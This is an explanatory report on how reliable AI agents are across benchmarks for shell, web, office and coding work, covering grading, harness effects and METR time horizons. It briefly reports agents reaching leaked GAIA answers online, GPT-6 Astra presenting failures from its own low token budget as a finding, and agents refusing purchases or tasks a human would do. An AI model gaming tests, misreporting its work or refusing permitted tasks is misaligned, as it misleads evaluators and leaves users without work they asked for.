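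| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | With equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra's failures cluster in particular tasks. It passed another attempt at the same task about 86% of the time after a success, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a few attempts at each task, and retrying a failed one usually doesn't help. About a quarter of cases had mixed results, and these are the hardest for a user to plan around.

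### What changed the score, and what didn't

On average, the choice of harness made little difference. Average scores ranged from 42.9% (Claude Code) to 45.2% (OpenClaw) across harnesses, and from 18.8% to 62.5% across models. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.36%, with the rest due to particular pairings and chance. The model's share was so large partly because some of the models tested were very weak. Among the five best models, it was 65.6%, and the harness's share was 16.5%.

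Particular pairings of model and harness mattered more. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in Pi, a small open-source harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. It beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. A developer should therefore compare models in the harness that will run them. *ShellBench* comes mainly from the foundation behind OpenClaw, but the results barely favor OpenClaw, which beat Pi by 0.01 points.

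A later revision covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The table shows seven of the models. An attempt failed on safety if it broke at least one safety requirement, for instance by disclosing private information in an email.

| Model | Attempts passed | All three passed | Runs that failed on safety | Estimated cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
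| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 9.5% | $0.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

The top three models are too close to rank. Because success varies so much from task to task, a different sample of 100 tasks could easily move a model's score by three or four points. The three differ far more in cost. A hundred attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost about $91 more than with GPT-6.1 Sol and produce about one more success. The average cost of a run also depends on the harness, ranging from $0.29 in Pi to $0.53 in OpenClaw.

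In the November runs, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement still broke a safety requirement. But some safety requirements partly measure completeness. In the public tasks, the one that agents failed most often is that the answer must include a plan to cover a child's school pickup, so an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it.

### Right answers without the evidence

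One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that suits a group and to name the exact files that determined the budget and timing. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but an email confirms a private booking there that evening. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, it failed solely because it didn't name the files.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported that agents with the leading models fail to fully complete four tasks in ten. That is accurate, but a task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion, so a good recommendation with a missing file name gets the same zero as a recommendation for a closed restaurant. The user did ask for the files, which an accountant might need but someone choosing dinner probably wouldn't. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work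 without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth among the harnesses to first.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. On a sample of individual criteria, it agreed with human graders 89.9% of the time. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and one mistaken fail is enough to fail a whole task. In a separate check, GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly graded 40 unchanged pieces of work and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, therefore warns that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge, which graded each run only once. Inconsistent grading may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's gap between 75.1% and 48.8%.

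### Four kinds of reliability

Success on every attempt is only one part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1. These are four of the twelve:

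| Dimension | Example of a metric | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the same request get the same result? | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | 4 successes in 5 runs: 0.36 |
| Robustness: does the agent cope with changes? | Accuracy on reworded requests divided by ordinary accuracy, at most 1 | 72% against 80%: 0.90 |
| Predictability: does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | 90% confident but wrong: 0.19 |
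| Safety: how often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of runs without a violation | 4 violations in 100 runs: 0.96 |

Other metrics measure how much an agent's actions, their order, and the cost vary from run to run. To test robustness, the researchers also made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Two further metrics of predictability are calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

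The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each five times on 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years. Reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved the most. Agents coped well with failing tools, but rewording a request often hurt their performance. Across runs, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

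The current results are in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, part of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard project for evaluating agents. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the gap has persisted in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

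Greater capability may not be enough to make an agent reliable, because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but point out that no such agent exists.

*ShellBench* has some evidence for each side. Stronger models repeated their successes more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate of passing all three attempts was 78% of its single-attempt pass rate, compared with 45% for GPT-6 Luna. But Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety requirement in 20.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 9.5%, although the two models passed almost the same share of attempts. Excluding runs that failed every criterion, which may have produced no work, the rates were 15.8% and 9.4%.

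The Princeton study's scoring of reliability is a more serious problem for its headline claim. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Suppose a model always fails a task, and its successor completes it in two of five runs. The successor is more useful, but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. On the dashboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other 14. Most robustness scores are also close to the maximum, so they have little room to rise. Overall reliability therefore ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Some of the difference between progress in reliability and progress in accuracy comes from the scales. Pass^k doesn't reward repeated failure, so it would be a better test of the claim.

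Other findings are better supported. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.54 for discrimination, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Although four fifths of its results are right, a user can't rely on the agent's confidence to decide which ones need checking.

The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling of tokens, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. In their post *New Paper*, they call the findings tentative but hope they help explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score well but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let developers reweight the dimensions or leave some out.

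### What distorts a score

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. The Princeton team therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy rose on the corrected set, and calibration improved for most agents, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

The formulas can be faulty too. In an early version of the Princeton study, the consistency metric used an estimate of variance that is slightly too large for this purpose. For a task with four successes in five runs, the metric was 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the software changed to 0. Every task with a mixed result scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded in one run or in four. Outside readers noticed, and the team corrected the error.

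**Leaked answers.** Researchers at Princeton University found three ways for their agents to reach GAIA's answers. A folder the agent could open held a file with the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many runs, agents went straight to one of the online copies. The researchers also found faults that lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

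A benchmark can score a crash as a bad answer. In *ShellBench*, 18.9% of the runs by Meta's Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code failed every criterion, which suggests that many produced no file to grade. Koc and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the harness or the servers were at fault. These failures probably explain much of the gap between the model's scores of 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi.

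**Unequal budgets.** More computation usually raises a score and can change a ranking. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra beat the newer GPT-6.2 Astra by 60.1% to 50.5% at the lowest reasoning effort, but the newer model led by 66.4% to 64.3% at the highest. The number of attempts also matters, and DeepSWE scored higher when it was given several.

An agent's score can depend on its harness as well as its model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. Those are its best scores in each harness, at different levels of effort. At the "high" level, it scored 54.8% in the standard harness at a cost of $40,705, and 99.9% in the other at a cost of $18,817.

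The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model doesn't have to repeat the same work. ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while OpenAI's setup is closer to what a customer would use.

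This 45-point gap is compatible with the small harness effect in *ShellBench*, whose five harnesses are all finished products and differ less in what the model can remember. For coding, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran three models in seven harnesses with the same prompts, tasks and time limits. Success rates and costs varied substantially with the harness even when the model stayed the same, so a score is incomplete without the name of the harness.

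### Testing an agent before relying on it

A public benchmark can help a developer choose which agents to try, but not decide whether one is reliable enough for a particular job. A test on the developer's own tasks can be fairly short:

1. Collect at least 30 varied tasks from the real work, including a few that are impossible or that the agent should ask about. For each, write down what counts as success and which actions are forbidden.
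2. Test the grader first. Give it some work that is known to be right and some that is known to be wrong, and have it grade the same piece twice.
3. Use the same model, harness, effort level and limits as in real use. Reset the files before each run, and make sure that the agent can't reach the answers.
4. Run every task at least five times. Then reword the requests, make some tools fail, and run the tasks again, as Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends.
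5. Report the share of attempts that succeed, the share of tasks that succeed every time, the cost, and the number of forbidden actions. Keep these separate, and read the trajectories of the failures.
6. Set the required scores according to who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything it does, but it shouldn't issue refunds unsupervised.
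7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the harness or a tool changes, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

An agent that completes n different tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 tasks and 1% after 300. Running the same 30 tasks ten times is not equivalent to running 300 different tasks, because failures cluster in particular tasks and the 30 may not include any of those.

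## How reliable agents are on web and office tasks

Agents now match or beat the people who tried the same tasks on several well-known tests of web and office work. But on 2026 tests built from the kind of work people delegate, even the best agents fail close to half the tasks, and often far more.

### The older tests

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other websites. One task is to plan the shortest drive around Pittsburgh's art museums and record the order in a project on the code-hosting site. Programs check the agent's written answer or inspect the site afterwards. When Shuyan Zhou and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2% of a sample. Researchers at ServiceNow later corrected faulty checks and released the new version as WebArena-Verified. Such errors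 are easy to miss because few test makers check their tasks twice. Of 26 other agent benchmarks that Koc and colleagues examined, only seven report having at least two people check every task.

*OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a virtual computer with ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet, a mail client and an image editor. It has 369 tasks, such as updating a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent transactions. Scripts then inspect the files and settings to check the result. A newer version, OSWorld 2.0, takes agents much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulated timings, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

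For BrowseComp, OpenAI had people write 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. When the writers tried one another's questions, they gave up on about 70% after two hours and answered about a quarter correctly, so the human score reflects how long they were willing to search as much as how well they could.

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, made τ-bench to test them. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing orders or bookings. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received any information the task requires. In τ²-bench the customer also has to do things, such as changing a setting on a phone, so the agent must give usable instructions.

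| Test | First score (history) | People | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4%, GPT-4, 2023 | 78.2% | 67.3%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 (corrected version) |
| OSWorld | 12.2%, GPT-4V, 2024 | 72.4% | 75.0%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 (corrected version) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | – | – | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| BrowseComp | 1.9%, GPT-4o with browsing, 2025 | About 25% | 82.7%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
| τ-bench, airline | 35.2%, GPT-4o, 2024 | – | Replaced by τ²-bench |
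| τ²-bench, telecom | 34%, GPT-4.1, 2025 | – | 98.7%, GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 61%, Operator, 2025 | – | 92.8%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 |

OpenAI measured the later scores itself, and some are for GPT-5 models that are already several releases old. Scores on the telecom tasks are now almost at the maximum. Sierra has since added a banking version in which the agent must find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. In early 2026, the best models completed only about a quarter of those tasks.

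### Live websites

The test in the last row of the table began as a challenge to the companies' claims. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge the results. Browser Use, an open-source agent, had advertised a score of about 89% on an earlier test, WebVoyager, but completed 30% of the new tasks. Most of the other agents did no better than SeeAct, the GPT-4V agent from early 2024, and only Operator reached 61%. WebVoyager had been too easy, since a simple agent that relied on web search could complete about half of its tasks.

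GPT-5.4's 92.8% a year later suggests that the gap has mostly closed, provided that OpenAI judged its runs as strictly as Xue and colleagues did. But the same model did very badly on ClawBench, another test on live sites. The benchmark's 153 everyday tasks, spread over 144 platforms, include buying something, booking an appointment and submitting an application (Trent, 2026, *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work*). The harness intercepts the final request, so no real order goes through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 just 6.5%. On a refreshed set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 later scored in the mid-40s.

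Trent's list of failures helps explain the difference. Some sites blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Some agents reached the checkout but would not complete the purchase, or refused a task that a human assistant would have done. Trent doesn't say how often each happened, so it isn't clear how much of the 6.5% reflects a lack of skill. ClawBench records a failure when an agent stops before spending money, even though its developer may have wanted it to stop.

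### Everyday requests

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of requests. Its 77 tasks include choosing a backpack under $75, finding a studio flat to rent and planning a trip. Many bags or flats could be right, so at least three people agreed in advance on success criteria for each task, rather than an answer key. Tasks have 7.6 criteria on average, including some that a reasonable user would expect without stating them. The criteria for the flat include a correctly calculated move-in cost within the user's limit and a quoted rent supported by the property's own page.

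Software checks the arithmetic and the format. GPT-5.4 then compares the agent's claims with the cited pages, as they are at the time of judging, and scores each part of the work from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. This standard is strict. If the total is the average score divided by five, work that scores 4 on every part gets 80% and fails.

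Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code, each passed 42 of 77 tasks (54.55%). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex, each passed 38. With one completed run per task, the 95% interval for the leaders is roughly 43% to 66%, so the order at the top is uncertain. Huang and colleagues reran any attempt that crashed or timed out until one finished, which makes the scores a little higher than a user would get. Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and effort, 32.3% of runs passed.

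The claim that the harness matters a great deal rests partly on an uneven comparison. GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% of the tasks in Codex and 32.47% in Qwen Code, but it ran at high effort in Codex and medium effort in Qwen Code. When it ran at medium effort in both, it passed 28.57% in Codex and 32.47% in Qwen Code. The comparison of four harnesses running GPT-5.6 Luna has the same problem.

The failure analysis is more useful. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify every part that scored below 5, after it agreed with their own labels on 92 of 100 samples. These are the deductions per 100 parts:

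| Cause | Four high-scoring agents | Six low-cost agents |
|---|---|---|
| Missing something the user needed but didn't state | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Research, such as unsupported or missing facts | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Delivery, such as invalid or inconsistent files | 11.3 | 21.4 |

In one task, a user who planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays wanted a quick look at the market first. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals. If they don't, the plan fails however good the market is. In more than half of the cases where high-scoring agents lost points for this kind of failure, the agent had found the missing point while working but left it out of the files it delivered or put it where the user was unlikely to see it.

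On research tasks, two thirds of the high-scoring agents' deductions were for claims that the cited page did not support. When a bookstore asked for sourced ways to grow its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the source included only the public mention. Cheaper agents made worse mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that a 2027 conference would be in Nashville, but the page it cited lists the location as Seattle.

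### Professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley, found that agents complete about one job task in four. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already finished, often after days or weeks of work, in 55 fields from law to manufacturing. Each of the 1,490 tasks provides input files and the software an expert would use. The agent works on a virtual machine for up to five hours, and a program usually checks its output against the expert's version. Many tasks have a condition that the output must meet to score at all. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the part would be.

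The main results cover 152 public tasks in three overlapping levels of difficulty. "Full pass" is the share of tasks that received full credit, and the mean score includes partial credit.

| Level | Codex with GPT-5.5: full pass | Mean score | Claude Code with Fable 5: full pass | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term, 67 tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum, 55 tasks | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
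| Last-Exam, 38 tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| All distinct tasks | 24.0% | – | 22.0% | – |

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives slightly higher figures for Codex, at 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest level. Both sets of figures are from the middle of the year. Trent reports that by late August GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 52.7% on one public index of the test, though that index mixes difficulty levels.

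Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that agents lack specialised knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. Programs with a graphical interface are the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents usually wrote improvised scripts instead.

The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had a better harness, so the models may not account for all of the rise.

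Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, including analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. The rubric was the standard Epoch applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the rubric, but Epoch would have rejected or returned every task if a person had submitted it. Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard, although two top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

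Most of the October failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. Agents did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

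### Why the scores differ so much

The evidence is strongest for stricter grading, because several tests scored the same work in two ways. On the easiest Berkeley tasks, Codex earned 64.7% with partial credit and 38.1% without. The leading agents on Epoch's test met 65% of the rubric but completed no task to the required standard. Huang and colleagues rescored one agent's work five times and got averages of about 86%, yet no agent in their study passed more than 54.55% of the tasks. In that study, 72% of the high-scoring agents' deductions still left them with 4 out of 5.

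WebArena and OSWorld are also pass-or-fail, but a typical task has one end state to check. Delegated work has many requirements, and the chance of failing at least one grows with their number, just as it grows with the number of steps. An agent that meets each of eight independent requirements 92% of the time meets all eight only 51% of the time (0.92⁸).

There is also direct evidence for **hidden requirements**, which account for about 29% of the deductions among EverydayBench's high-scoring agents (16.5 of 57.3). A related difficulty is that real workplaces contain a lot of material irrelevant to the task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents in a simulated company built before its tasks with agents in an environment built around each task. Agents met 68.0% of the criteria in the simulated company and 76.7% in the environments built around each task. Agents that found the evidence they needed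 did about equally well in both, which suggests that the extra difficulty was in finding it. The study had only eight tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

Changes to web pages affect pass rates less than one might expect. Pass rates measure fresh work, and three agents that did the tasks from scratch a month apart showed no steady decline. But when Huang and colleagues judged the same finished work again after 30 days, its average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% because prices, reviews and availability had changed, which matters to someone who acts on a month-old recommendation. Robot checks and login pages are a separate obstacle on live sites, and ClawBench suggests that they can be a large one.

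**Longer tasks** are the most obvious explanation but have the weakest evidence. The two leading agents in EverydayBench worked for seven or eight minutes on average and failed 45% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 tasks that took it about 40 minutes. In the Berkeley study, a simple harness with GPT-5.5 spent about 18 minutes on each of the easiest tasks and 28 on each of the hardest, but its full-pass rate fell from 32.8% to 2.6%. An agent's running time can differ from the time a person would need, and an agent may give up early on a hard task. Even so, these figures fit a lack of specialised knowledge better than an inability to keep working.

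The choice of tasks widens the gap too. Companies can train agents on the older tests or on copies of the same sites, as WebRL did, while new tests tend to keep the tasks that agents still fail. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Scores on Epoch's set can therefore stay low while agents take over more of its staff's work.

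## How reliable agents are on software tasks

Agents now pass about four fifths of the tasks on coding tests where the first models failed nearly all. Developers can't use those scores to predict how much finished work to expect, because many of the tests are faulty and passing patches are often not good enough to use. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would have rejected about half of the passing patches they reviewed.

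### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds each task from a GitHub issue that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix. The harness then runs the two groups of tests described earlier, which here come from the original pull request and are never available to the agent. At first, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks.

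Some of the early failures on SWE-bench were due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions vague issues that could reasonably be read in several ways, though the tests accepted only one, and tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version alone. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but said it was limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

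By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One issue asks a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A working fix with any other function name fails.
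- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One pull request had fixed three bugs in the same function, but the task describes only the last.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for real improvement.

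GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests expected a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one when given only the task's ID. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

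OpenAI later retracted that recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported much the same problems. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

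A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but if the engineers are right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of those tasks were too easy, because an incomplete fix could pass their tests. On others, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on version 4 of Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to do through a command line, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. Scores on the benchmark's several versions can't be compared with each other, which makes it hard to track progress with it over several years.

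### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. The resulting graph became well known. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

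METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times in their successful attempts. The agent then gets six attempts at each task, reviewers check for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the curve is

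P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (ln t − ln h)))

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

These are some of the 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, plus a later one from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

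| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that guess was much too low.

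A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so it doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one.

### From half the time to four times in five

In February 2026 METR put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success, but only 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in the way it fitted the curves, and Cotra's 12 hours dates from two days later. The February pair still illustrates how much the required success rate matters. The two lengths differ by a factor of 13.8, so

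b = ln 4 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.53

because success at 80% means odds of four to one. The curve then predicts:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

Extrapolating the curve puts 99% success at tasks of about nine seconds, though the curve probably doesn't hold for tasks that short. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the estimate.

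The curve is also too shallow for length to be the main cause of failure. Suppose an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, as in the earlier pⁿ formula. With a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, its 80% horizon would be

14.5 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 4.7 hours

instead of one. So the agent fails some fairly short tasks and completes some very long ones. METR gives a direct example with GPT-5, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It completed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who knows only that a job takes two hours can't tell which group it belongs to.

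### Objections to the metric

METR's current published method uses 228 tasks, of which only 31, up from 14, take people eight hours or more. When an agent solves nearly all the tasks, it has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

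**Estimated human times.** METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the others. Even the measured times are uncertain. They leave out people who tried and failed, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the other direction, because its contractors don't know the project and take longer than someone who works on it every day.

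A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor. The analysis did not test what happens if stronger people did the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

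Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range. If Fithian is right, the graph overstates the progress of those two years relative to what came after.

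METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly easy to score by program, and METR largely acknowledges the limits of such tasks. It compares a time horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels, which supports the trend more than any particular number of hours.

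### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's tests of public models with the automation of AI research in mind. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially on tasks where software can check the result.

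Models did less well on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The designs have improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

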